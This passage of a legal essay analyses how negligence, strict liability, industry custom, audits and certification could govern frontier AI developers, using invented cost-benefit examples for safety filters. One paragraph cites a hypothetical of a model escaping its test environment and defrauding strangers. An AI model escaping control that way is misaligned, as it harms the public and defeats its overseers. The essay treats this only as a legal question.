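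The government also had to show actual failures. It lost *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988) when it relied on circumstantial evidence that the brakes of another GM model locked up. The D.C. Circuit called the situation "starkly different" from the earlier cases, in which many wheels and arms had broken.

### One model under each reading

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that has refusal training but no output filter for biology. Its advisers estimate that the yearly chance of the model enabling an attack that kills 5,000 people is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The advisers cannot narrow the range because no one has carried out such an attack with a model's help. The expected number of deaths is between 0.05 and 5 a year. A filter would prevent four-fifths of them and cost $20 million a year, including the value of the legitimate questions it blocks.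 Each life saved would cost between $5 million and $500 million.

| Reading | Does cost affect the finding? | Is release without the filter an unreasonable risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Mower and pool slide cases | Yes | Probably, if the state proves that the danger is real and the filter works |
| Asbestos ruling of 1991 | Yes, with detailed figures | Only if the court accepts the higher estimates |
| Chemicals law since 2016 | No | Probably, and perhaps even with the filter |
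| Cadillac steering ruling | The court did not weigh it | Yes if the refusals are known to fail in use, otherwise doubtful |

Under the mower and slide cases, the state does not have to prove that the disaster is likely, because it would be so large. The parties would argue mostly about the filter, and a developer that added it could probably release the model.

A court following the asbestos ruling would have trouble with the range of cost estimates. At $5 million per life saved, the filter is cheaper than any of the bans the judges criticized, but at $500 million it is several times as expensive as the costliest of them. If the state could not defend the higher estimates of danger, the developer could release the model without a filter. If the state tried to keep the model off the market, the court might ask whether customers would move to a rival with weaker safeguards, as the asbestos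 court asked about brakes.

If cost is irrelevant, so is the model's usefulness. A chance of up to 1 in 1,000 a year of killing 5,000 people looks unreasonable by itself. The filter lowers that to a chance of up to 1 in 5,000, but a judge who cannot consider cost has no obvious reason to accept that either. When even the lower risk is unreasonable, the EPA can still choose an affordable restriction at the second stage. Print B had no second stage, so this reading could have kept a very useful model off the market permanently.

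Under the Cadillac ruling, the state would argue that each successful way around the model's refusals is like a broken steering arm, and the developer's low forecast of deaths might not be a sufficient defense. The comparison is imperfect because a driver loses control every time an arm snaps, while a novice with good instructions for growing a pathogen may still fail.

The mower and slide cases fit print B best because they account for both the scale of the harm and the cost of preventing it, and they allow the state to act before anyone is hurt.

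### A court without an agency

The judges in the mower and asbestos cases reviewed an agency's findings on how dangerous the products were rather than deciding that themselves. The mower record ran to 35,000 pages and included injury figures from 119 hospital emergency rooms, and the Fifth Circuit wrote that weighing diverse technical data was beyond the capacity of any court. A New York judge applying print B would have had to weigh the technical evidence without agency findings to review or comparable injury figures for AI models.

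The car cases are closer, but even in those, an agency investigated, heard the manufacturer's side and issued a decision before anyone went to court. The mower standard also applied to the whole industry and gave it almost three years' notice, which a judgment against a single developer could not do.

The attorney general would also have had a heavier burden of proof than an agency. Courts uphold an agency's rule if "substantial evidence" supports it, which the Fifth Circuit described as less than the weight of the evidence. Agencies still lost under that test. The attorney general would have had to meet the ordinary civil standard by proving that an unreasonable risk more likely than not existed, though not that a catastrophe was more likely than not. A lawyer can prove a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe to that standard, but only with experts whose estimates the judge trusts, and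 the developer would call its own experts.

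## Weighing the cost of a safeguard against the risk

Judges in the lawn mower and asbestos cases weighed the cost of a precaution against the danger it would remove. Courts make a similar comparison in negligence cases to decide whether someone took reasonable care. They would have made this comparison under SB 1047, and would make it today if an injured person sued the developer of a frontier model.

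### The sunken barge

In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier after two men working from a tug failed to secure them properly. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody noticed the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

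The companies responsible for the tug argued that the barge's owner should bear part of the loss because it had left the barge unattended. Judge Learned Hand decided the point in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. For example, a 10 percent chance of a $1,000 loss is an expected loss of $100, so the owner should take a $50 precaution that would prevent it.

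Hand decided the case without doing this arithmetic. He noted that the harbor was crowded, that the January days were short and that wartime haste made careless work likely. He weighed these risks against the attendant's freedom, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had a good excuse. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

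### The modern test

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements. Section 3 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on physical and emotional harm, published in 2010, adopts Hand's three variables as the "primary factors" in deciding whether someone lacked reasonable care. These are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would "eliminate or reduce" the risk. According to the official comments, this is a cost-benefit test, and even an unlikely harm can make conduct negligent if the harm would be severe and the precaution is not very burdensome.

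A Restatement does not bind any court, but judges in both states already weigh these factors. *Harmful Precautions* (Perry, 2023) cites decisions of the highest courts of New York and California that weigh them without mentioning Hand. Other scholars object that courts seldom use the Hand formula, and judges do not normally give it to juries. The judge tells jurors to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, so any calculation would have to come from the lawyers and their experts.

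A jury might also reject the calculation. Some scholars argue that it is wrong to impose a substantial risk on other people for one's own gain, even if preventing the harm would cost more than the expected loss. Jurors might well agree if they learned that a developer had assigned a dollar value to thousands of lives and decided not to use a filter.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A safeguard costs a developer $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, a reduction of 8 in 10,000. The hypothetical court counts each death as a loss of $13 million, which is of the same order as the figures federal agencies use to assess safety rules.

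| Deaths if the disaster happens | Total loss | Expected saving per year | Does the saving exceed $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.3 billion | About $1 million | No |
| 4,800 | $62 billion | About $50 million | Break-even |
| 100,000 | $1.3 trillion | About $1 billion | Yes |

The first row matches the casualty threshold for critical harm in the RAISE Act as passed, so a disaster could be large enough for the statute to cover and still be far too small to justify this safeguard. But the court would have to add up every foreseeable harm the safeguard reduces, because the Restatement considers the overall risk and not just the danger to one victim, so a safeguard that also stopped many smaller crimes would be easier to justify.

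The table compares the safeguard's cost with the reduction in expected loss, whereas Hand's formula compares it with the whole expected loss. At 4,000 deaths, the whole expected loss is $52 million a year, which is more than the safeguard costs. But the safeguard removes only about $42 million of that loss, which is less than it costs, so a developer could reasonably do without it. Section 3 covers this point with the words "or reduce".

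Law and economics scholars compare the cost of each added precaution with the additional risk it removes. If P1 and B1 are the probability of harm and the cost of precautions at one level of care, and P2 and B2 are those at the next level up, the developer should adopt the higher level only if (P1 − P2) × L is greater than B2 − B1. Suppose a disaster would kill 10,000 people, and a simpler safeguard costs $5 million and cuts the yearly chance of that disaster to 1 in 2,500.

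| Level of care | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $0 | 1 in 1,000 | $130 million | $130 million |
| Simpler safeguard | $5 million | 1 in 2,500 | $52 million | $57 million |
| Full safeguard | $50 million | 1 in 5,000 | $26 million | $76 million |

The full safeguard costs $50 million and saves $104 million compared with having no safeguard. Compared with the simpler safeguard, it costs an extra $45 million and saves only an extra $26 million. Under the marginal test, reasonable care therefore requires only the simpler safeguard.

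According to section 3, courts do not usually apply the marginal test. They let the plaintiff name a precaution, then compare what the defendant did with what would have happened if it had taken that precaution. A developer with no safeguard could therefore lose to a plaintiff who names the expensive one. But if the developer already had the simpler safeguard, the court would compare the expensive one with that, and the developer would get the benefit of the marginal test even if the court did not adopt it.

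### Unknown probabilities and unlimited losses

A court would have trouble finding the probabilities to put into these tables. No frontier model has contributed to a disaster on this scale, so experts have no record of past events to work from. If they overestimate the chances tenfold, the break-even point for the $50 million safeguard is 48,000 deaths, not 4,800. It is also uncertain how much a safeguard reduces the risk. A developer can measure how many test requests a filter stops, but this doesn't settle the question, because an attacker who meets the filter will try something else.

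Courts have faced milder versions of this problem. In 2008, the Second Circuit cited Hand's formula in a case about a Staten Island ferry that crashed into a pier when its only pilot lost consciousness. The court found that a crash could be devastating but was very unlikely, and that keeping a second captain near the controls was a relatively small burden. According to Perry, the court found those quantities hard to compare, so it looked to safety regulations and then held the city negligent. In 2018, another federal appeals court considered a case about a tanker that struck an abandoned anchor in the Delaware River. It doubted that a sonar search would have been worth its cost, partly because it was unclear whether sonar would have found the anchor. A developer could make the same argument about an unproven safeguard.

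The court could make its task easier by calculating how much the safeguard must reduce the risk to justify its cost. For a disaster that would kill 100,000 people, the $50 million safeguard is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by at least 1 in 26,000. An expert who cannot say whether the reduction is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 can still testify that it exceeds that threshold. For a disaster that would kill 100 people, the required reduction is 1 in 26, and few experts would testify that the safeguard achieves it.

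This method fails when the possible loss has no upper limit. If a disaster could kill all eight billion people, a safeguard that lowers its chance by one in a billion has an expected benefit of about $100 million, twice its cost. A plaintiff could then justify almost any precaution by finding an expert who won't say the chance is zero. Judges can use the word "foreseeable" in section 3 to limit such claims, for example by requiring evidence of how the disaster would happen, such as tests showing that the model can do the dangerous steps. But they should be wary of ignoring extreme losses altogether, since the safeguard in the worked example is worth buying only because of disasters that kill thousands.

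### The cost to users and the cost of delay

The $50 million in the example covers only the developer's own expenses. A safeguard that blocks legitimate requests also causes losses for other people. A toxicologist may lose a week's work, and a hospital's security team may take longer to repair a flaw because the safeguard blocks questions about it. If these losses come to $30 million a year, the safeguard's full cost is $80 million, and the break-even point rises to about 7,700 deaths.

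Courts do not consistently count such losses. In *Crane v. Smith* (1943), a three-year-old put her finger into a coffee grinder that a shop had placed in the aisle. As the burden of moving it, the California Supreme Court considered only the interference with the owner's affairs, and nobody raised the effect on employees. New Hampshire's highest court took a wider view in *Cooley v. Public Service Co.* (1940), in which a falling power cable sent a loud noise down a telephone line and injured a woman. Wire baskets might have kept the cable off the line, but they could also have left it hanging live above the street. The court held that the company was not negligent because the risk of electrocution to people in the street was much greater than the risk to telephone users.

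Perry argues that courts should count every reasonably foreseeable burden of a precaution, whoever bears it, and a comment to section 3 supports him. This seems right for frontier models, since the main drawback of a strict filter is its effect on users. Counting that effect would also create a problem of evidence, because the developer has the records of refused requests and would have a strong reason to describe the blocked work as valuable.

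Delaying a release is also a safeguard, and most of its cost is the benefits people would otherwise have had. If the developer in the example needs six months to finish its safeguard, and the disaster would kill 100,000 people, waiting would avoid $650 million in expected harm, the whole risk of an unprotected release for half a year. If the developer and its users would together lose $800 million by waiting, releasing the model at once is reasonable, even though going without the safeguard permanently would not be. If the court counted only the developer's own loss of, say, $300 million, releasing at once would be negligent.

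When the proposed precaution is to give up an activity, some courts weigh the danger against the activity's usefulness to society. They would still have to decide how much of that usefulness would be lost by delaying a model's release, which may be little if customers can use a rival's model in the meantime. The calculation also assumes that the developer can add the safeguard after release. A developer that publishes the model's weights cannot do this, so waiting becomes much more valuable.

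### Losses the developer could not pay

In the example, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would cause a loss of $1.3 trillion, more than almost any company could pay. A developer's inability to pay affects whether the threat of a lawsuit would persuade it to buy the safeguard. The safeguard's reasonableness stays the same, because the formula uses the harm to the victims regardless of whether the developer could compensate them.

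A company cannot lose more than it has. If the developer is worth $40 billion, the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by only $32 million a year, so it saves money by leaving the safeguard out and risking bankruptcy. The threat of liability justifies spending the $50 million only for a company worth at least $62.5 billion. A court order issued before release avoids this problem, because the developer has to obey it however little money it has.

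Congress dealt with a similar problem for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the act caps liability for a reactor accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Victims can expect quick payment up to the cap, but the cap does not make an accident less likely or less harmful. Losses above it fall on the victims unless the government pays.

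### The case for strict liability

Even if a court could measure everything, negligence law would not make developers pay for all the risk they create. In the example, a developer that buys the full safeguard still has a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster each year. If the disaster would kill 100,000 people, the expected loss is $260 million a year. The developer owes nothing for that loss because it took every precaution that passed the test.

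This remaining danger is central to Weil's argument for strict liability, which holds a developer liable no matter how careful it was. He wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to build highly reliable frontier systems, so following every known best practice would not make them safe. Under negligence law, a plaintiff cannot fault a developer for omitting a precaution that nobody has invented. A developer that had to pay for the remaining $260 million would have a reason to look for new precautions, or to train fewer dangerous models if it found none.

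The last of these reasons comes from a general point in the economics of law: negligence liability controls how carefully a company acts but does little to limit how much it does. A developer that takes reasonable care with each release can double its number of releases, and roughly double the remaining danger, without becoming liable for the increase. Courts could treat doing less of an activity as another precaution, and a comment to section 3 allows a plaintiff to argue that an activity was unreasonable from the start. But Perry found that American courts have seldom considered the broader question of how much of an activity is too much.

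Negligence law reaches somewhat further than Weil suggests. A court could find that a reasonable developer would have spent more on safety research, or would have waited because no adequate safeguard existed. But a plaintiff who argued that the developer did too little research would have to prove what more research would have found and that the finding would have come in time to prevent the harm, which few could do.

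Weil thinks courts could adopt strict liability without a new statute, by applying the rule on abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The rule covers an activity that is not in common usage and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors". Very few companies train frontier models, so he considers the common-usage condition clearly met. A developer would answer that the relevant activity is using the models, which millions of people do every day. Weil expects courts to be reluctant to put any software development in this category.

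### Innovation and insurance

The usual objection to strict liability is that it would discourage useful inventions. Weil replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable. That is true if the developer receives enough of the benefit. A model that helps chemists find a new drug also benefits patients who never pay the developer. A company that had to pay for all of a model's harm but received only part of its benefit might hold back a model that would leave the public better off.

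Perry identifies a related defect, which is that a developer under strict liability compares its own spending with the damages it expects to pay and ignores what its precautions cost other people. If the disaster would kill 6,000 people, the safeguard that costs the developer $50 million and its users $30 million prevents about $62 million in expected harm. The developer buys it, although the total cost is $80 million. In practice, this would mean a model that refuses too much. Perry would reduce damages to reflect the benefit other people get from a lower level of care, but this could leave some victims with very little.

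Weil wants insurance to be compulsory, partly because an insurer would be a second and more cautious judge of whether to release a model. But Dean Ball (2025) reports in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that after American courts expanded product liability in the decades before the 1980s, makers of vaccines and airplanes, day care providers and even towns found that insurance had become unaffordable or unavailable. He blames the uncertainty of the liability system, and insurers would know even less about frontier models.

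If no insurer will offer a policy, compulsory insurance amounts to a ban. Weil would accept that result for a model whose dangers exceed its benefits, but insurers may also refuse because they cannot estimate the risk. He concedes that the largest losses are uninsurable. He proposes to address them through punitive damages for smaller accidents, which would help only if smaller accidents happen first.

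Ball also cites estimates that only about half the money paid in injury lawsuits reaches victims, compared with 85 percent under the federal program that compensates people harmed by vaccines. This is a good argument for a compensation fund, but a fund alone would give developers little reason to prevent harm.

### Juries, open models and platform technologies

Ball considers tort liability America's default way of governing frontier AI, but he directs most of his criticism at negligence. He warns that judges and randomly chosen jurors with no expertise would write the first real safety standards, based on the facts of whichever case arrived first. He adds that one bad ruling could set American developers back months in their competition with China. Fathom, where Ball is a fellow, sympathizes with the juror who must decide whether a company chose the right tests ten years earlier, when the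 field was new.

These problems are serious for negligence but less serious for strict liability, because a jury applying strict liability would not have to decide whether the developer's tests were adequate, only whether the model caused the harm and how much to award. Ball proposes letting developers earn protection from some lawsuits by meeting standards set by private experts.

Ball also argues that any form of liability would in practice be strict for developers that publish their models' weights, because they could always have been safer by keeping the weights private. That does not follow under Hand's formula, because a court would have to weigh the burden of keeping them private, including the loss to everyone who would have studied or adapted the model. His fear is more realistic if courts count only the developer's own losses, since a company that gives its model away may lose little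 money by withholding it, while the public loses a lot.

Ball's broadest objection is that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone network. People who lose money to a telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and Ball thinks making platform companies pay for all misuse would be like making them pay for the harms of civilization itself. Because intelligence contributes to everything people do, he doubts courts could identify any harm that a developer could not have been expected to foresee.

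The comparison to a telephone company is persuasive for everyday crimes, such as a fraudster using a model to write emails, but weaker for mass-casualty weapons. A telephone company does not compose what its customers say, while a model writes the instructions and its developer can train it to refuse. The state bills also covered only a short list of extreme harms, so a court would not have needed to decide whether every kind of misuse was foreseeable.

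Ball's objection does not extend to a model that acts on its own. If one escaped from a company's test environment and began defrauding strangers, he writes, the company could and probably should face liability. The rule on abnormally dangerous activities fits such an escape better than it fits misuse, because it covers danger that remains when everyone involved takes reasonable care. An escape can happen even if the developer and all its users are careful. But a terrorist who asks a model for help with a weapon is not taking care, so a court could decide that the rule does not cover the attack.

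## Industry practice, standards and certificates as evidence of care

A court that cannot calculate whether a safeguard was worth its cost can look at what other companies do. If a developer does not filter its model's answers about pathogens and every comparable developer does, the omission is evidence that it did not take reasonable care. This comparison is much easier than estimating the chance of a pandemic, but it is unreliable if the industry's usual practices are poor.

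### The tugs without radios

Judge Learned Hand dealt with this weakness in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before the case of the *Anna C*. In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, around midnight on the 8th in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost the last barge in its tow off the New Jersey coast. The barges had leaked and their pumps had failed, but the trial judge also blamed the tugs because they had no working radio to warn them of the storm.

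An economics handout, Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, reprints the case's famous passage. The tugs carried radios, but these were broken and were the private property of the men on board, "partly a toy". Only one towing line supplied its tugs with sets. Hand accepted that prudent conduct is usually common conduct, but he wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". He added that some precautions are so important that a company is not excused for omitting them even if nobody else takes them.

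Hand did not have to rule against a common practice to decide the case. He found no custom either way, since some tugs had radios and others did not, and he held that the owners who thought radios necessary were right and the rest were "too slack". Kierans and colleagues cite the case as a ruling against a common practice, which slightly overstates what he decided.

The facts also favored the cargo owners. A good radio cost little and was fairly reliable, and the evening forecast would have told the captains that the wind was strengthening. Four other tows had already taken shelter because of a milder forecast and a falling barometer. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would likewise want to identify a safeguard that was inexpensive, dependable, already in use somewhere, and able to prevent the harm. Prevention would be the hardest to prove, since an attacker blocked by a filter may try something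 else.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* adopts Hand's rule in section 13 and extends it to departures from custom. Following custom is evidence of care but does not rule out negligence. Departing from custom is evidence of negligence but does not prove it. The rule on departures protects unusual developers. For example, a company that sells its model only to twelve laboratories it has inspected may not need the filter that its competitors use for the general public.

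### Doctors, lawyers and AI developers

Custom matters much more in malpractice cases against doctors and lawyers. *AI Malpractice* (Choi 2024) explains that the jury may decide only whether the professional departed from customary practice, not whether the custom was reasonable. The plaintiff usually needs an expert witness to establish the custom. In many states, a member of the profession must also certify that the claim has merit before a court will hear it. A doctor who belongs to a minority school of thought is not negligent just because most doctors disagree with it.

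The professional standard can be stricter or looser than reasonable care, because a profession may expect more or less of its members than a jury would. Courts defer to the profession because patients die and clients lose cases even when the professional has done well, and a juror who sees only the bad result will find it easy to blame someone.

Choi would extend this treatment to an occupation that meets three conditions. Its science must be so uncertain that practitioners have to rely on judgment, bad outcomes must be common as a result, and society must need the service anyway. In earlier work he concluded that software developers qualify. He finds AI developers a less clear case because they make fewer decisions than programmers do. They mostly take a standard network design, choose some settings, assemble data and let an algorithm do the rest. But those decisions rest more on "folk wisdom"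 than on theory, and the risk of harm is serious, so he thinks the first two conditions still tend to favor professional treatment.

Choi doubted the third. In 2024 few people would have suffered without these models, and some of the field's best-known researchers were warning that AI might threaten humanity. It is hard to trust an occupation to govern itself when its leaders say it can't. Choi compared AI to early aviation, when lawmakers called flying ultrahazardous and imposed strict liability because planes were dangerous and not yet essential. He would start with strict liability for AI too. Later, courts could apply ordinary reasonable care where experts agree on basic practices, and the malpractice rule where they do not.

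Choi's essay for a wider audience, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), is more favorable to custom than his work from earlier that year. It describes customary care as arguably the better fit, because practices change quickly and a single standard would be hard to distill. Under a customary-care standard, experts would have to tell a court what the industry actually does, and obviously unacceptable conduct would still lead to liability. Sharma (2025) observes that Choi still does not recommend trying to turn AI development into a profession.

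The main danger, according to a review of his article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, is that a developer escapes liability if the industry has no norms for responsible release, because an expert cannot name a custom that the developer broke. The tug owner in the 1932 case had broken no custom either, but was still held liable. The choice between the two rules therefore matters most where an industry has no established customs, as with many safeguards against mass-casualty harm.

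A developer could argue the third condition more strongly today than in 2024, since many more businesses depend on these models. Even so, ordinary reasonable care suits safeguards better. Choi's examples of professional judgment are mostly technical choices about how to train a network. A safeguard case would concern whether to release a model after a bad test result, or how carefully to check customers' identities, and jurors can judge those decisions with an expert's help. Surgery also differs from a model release in who bears the risk. Patients accept the risk of an operation because they hope to benefit, whereas the victims of a pathogen may never have used the model.

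Courts have occasionally overridden custom even in medicine. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held two eye doctors negligent for not testing a young patient for glaucoma, although doctors did not routinely test people under 40. The test was simple, cheap and harmless, and the patient had lost much of her sight. The court quoted Hand's opinion in the tugboat case, *The T.J. Hooper*.

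### A custom made by a handful of companies

SB 1047's third factor would have had courts compare a developer's protocol with those of companies that had trained comparably powerful models. The factor was "relevant but not conclusive", so legislators in effect chose Hand's rule over the malpractice rule. But Hand was writing about a coastal trade with many towing companies, whereas very few companies train frontier models.

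Because there are so few frontier developers, each one helps set the standard by which a court will judge it. Suppose there are five, and three of them hire outside biologists to test every new model. A fourth that does not is in the minority and would have trouble explaining why. If one of the three then drops the tests to save six weeks, only two of the five still run them, and the fourth company's unchanged protocol compares better with its peers'.

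The standard can also rise quickly. If one developer adopts an inexpensive filter that clearly works, a plaintiff can argue that the other four are lax. Ball expects the practices of leading companies to become a benchmark for the rest, and Choi thinks a small, technically similar group will find it easier to agree on good practice. It is less clear how soon the others must catch up. Choi would not expect a reasonable developer to adopt cutting-edge research that few have tried in practice. A developer may also have to build its own version of a rival's filter and might not know how the rival did it, whereas any tug owner could buy a radio.

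Companies could solve that problem by sharing what they know, but Ball warns that direct exchanges between competitors may violate antitrust law. He suggests that the government or a private oversight body could act as an intermediary. Without one, a court might find that developers had failed to learn from each other, partly because their lawyers had advised them against sharing information.

### What the leading frameworks promise

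Developers' published frameworks would be the most obvious evidence of custom. Those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and match safeguards to them, as the state laws expect. The companies differ more in what they say they will do if a safeguard is not ready or a rival goes ahead without one.

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

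The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development for one with "Critical" capability. But OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

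All three conditions are understandable, since a careful company that stops alone may lose its customers to a careless one. But one developer could relax a safeguard because a rival had done so, and in a court that relied heavily on custom, the rival could then defend its own decision by pointing to the first developer. Under Hand's rule, the court can still find both negligent.

A plaintiff might also cite Anthropic's earlier promise as evidence that the company once considered a pause practical. Anthropic could reply that pausing while others continue would not make the public safer. That is a serious argument under the test in section 3 of the Restatement, because a precaution that does not reduce the risk does not justify any burden. It would be less convincing if the harm came from a weakness in Anthropic's model that competitors' models did not share. Changing a policy is not careless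 by itself, and treating every revision as an admission would discourage companies from making promises.

Outside comparisons of developers' safety practices exist, though a court would have to treat them cautiously. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked a panel of experts to grade seven developers for its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic received the highest overall grade (C+), followed by OpenAI (C) and Google DeepMind (C−). Only those three reported substantial testing for capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber terrorism.

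Under SB 1047, Anthropic could fairly have cited such a ranking to show that its protocol was "superior", and the plaintiff could just as fairly have answered that the highest grade was a C+. But the index covers much more than safeguards, and it came out before Anthropic's 2026 revision. An expert who had compared companies on the specific measure at issue, such as how they test their biology filters, would be more useful to a jury.

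### Written standards and the Illinois audit

A written standard can give a court a more stable benchmark than the practices of five competing developers. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force because American courts can use them to decide what counts as reasonable practice. Choi agrees that following a useful standard would be persuasive evidence of care, but says it would not automatically prove it.

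Existing standards are vague. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists aims such as safety, resilience and fairness, but leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment". NIST acknowledges that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure these qualities. A developer could therefore claim to follow the framework with almost any level of protection, and a plaintiff would struggle to prove otherwise.

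Kierans and colleagues want the next version to require records of how and why a company traded one risk against another. Their model is aviation, where the standard for aircraft software requires documents that regulators can trace through every stage of development. Choi more modestly suggests a list of the worst practices in AI, similar to the lists that cybersecurity bodies have begun to make for their field. Experts who disagree about the best filter might still agree that nobody should keep a frontier model's weights on an unencrypted laptop.

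Illinois has chosen to have outside auditors check compliance. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the House had passed it by 110 votes to none. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's SB 53 closely, including the requirement that large developers describe in a framework how they "approach" each topic. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

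Every year, a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the act's framework section. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and without taking notes. The report must explain any material deviation from the act's requirements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

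The audit mainly tests whether the company follows its plan. An Illinois auditor could report that the developer whose model refused only 166 of 200 requests for help with biological weapons had substantially complied, if its paperwork was in order. The auditor might criticize the internal controls, but the act does not set a minimum refusal rate.

In a later negligence suit, the developer would show the jury its clean audit. The audit deserves some weight, because a company that follows its plan is less likely to have switched off a filter without anyone noticing. The plaintiff would reply that the auditor had never judged the plan itself. A critical audit would seriously damage the developer's defense. If the auditor had recommended a second reviewer for release decisions and the company had ignored the advice for a year, the report would prove that the company knew of the weakness. Redactions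 might hide some of this from the public, but the company must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

The developer also chooses the auditor and pays the bill each year. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee for any one audit is fixed. California's AB 1405, as proposed in 2025, addressed this conflict of interest with a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct.

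Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, which expressly rules out private suits, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. That bar does not by itself defeat an ordinary negligence claim. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These penalties match New York's.

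### Laws that give compliance a legal effect

At common law, a company that obeys a regulation can still be negligent. Section 16 of the Restatement treats compliance with a statute as evidence of care, but a jury may find that evidence insufficient. In *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), the US Supreme Court let a jury decide whether a railroad should have posted a flagman or put up a gate at a Detroit crossing, although the authorities had not ordered either. The main exception is a statute that forbids the precaution, since obeying such a statute is not negligent.

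Legislatures can change this default by giving compliance more weight. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for example, required developers of AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care against discrimination. If a developer met the act's specific duties, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Legislators later postponed the act's start from February to June 2026.

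In 2018, Ohio went further for cybersecurity by giving businesses a defense against negligence claims over data breaches. To use it, a business must prove that it maintained and followed a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as one of NIST's. That proof defeats the claim even if a jury would have wanted a better program. What counts as a suitable program depends on the business's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data.

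California legislators considered a stronger version for AI in Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the bill originally provided civil immunity for harm caused by a model or application that an approved private body had certified. The law firm Pillsbury called this protection a "certification shield" and described it as an affirmative defense, which a developer would have to raise and prove.

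Legislators rewrote the bill before passing it. An analysis for the California Legislature describes a later version in which a new state commission would designate "independent verification organizations", such as companies, nonprofits or groups of universities. The bill became law on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and CalMatters' *SB 813* lists its final subject as independent verification organizations. The summary in MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) describes a framework for third-party assessments and does not mention protection from lawsuits. This suggests that legislators had removed the immunity by then, but the summary is only one sentence long and cannot prove it. If the law gives verification no special effect in court, a developer can still offer a favorable assessment as evidence, and the plaintiff can challenge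 it.

OpenAI supported Illinois SB 3444, a bill that would have shielded developers from liability when their models caused catastrophic harm. Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, whose official summary includes audits and penalties but no such shield.

| Law or proposal | What the company must do | Effect on a claim that it was careless |
|---|---|---|
| Common-law default | Comply with regulations | Evidence of care, which a jury may find insufficient |
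| Colorado's 2024 act | Meet the act's specific duties | The court presumes care unless the state proves otherwise |
| Ohio's 2018 law | Follow a program based on a recognized security framework | A complete defense if the company proves that it did |
| SB 813 in March 2025 | Have the model certified | Immunity for harm the model causes |
| Ball's proposal | Join an approved private body and meet its standards | Protection from tort claims over misuse by customers |

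### What a certificate can replace

Certificates would let a developer know before release which safeguards are enough, which addresses Hochul's complaint about specificity better than any of the state texts do. Specialists would write the standards, so a jury would not have to invent them after a disaster. Ohio's law also gives businesses a reason to build security programs they might otherwise put off.

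That approach suits data security better than frontier safeguards. Data breaches are common, so standards bodies have a long record of which controls fail, and the usual losses are limited. No comparable record exists for safeguards against biological weapons, and a mistake in the standard could lead to thousands of deaths before anyone corrected it.

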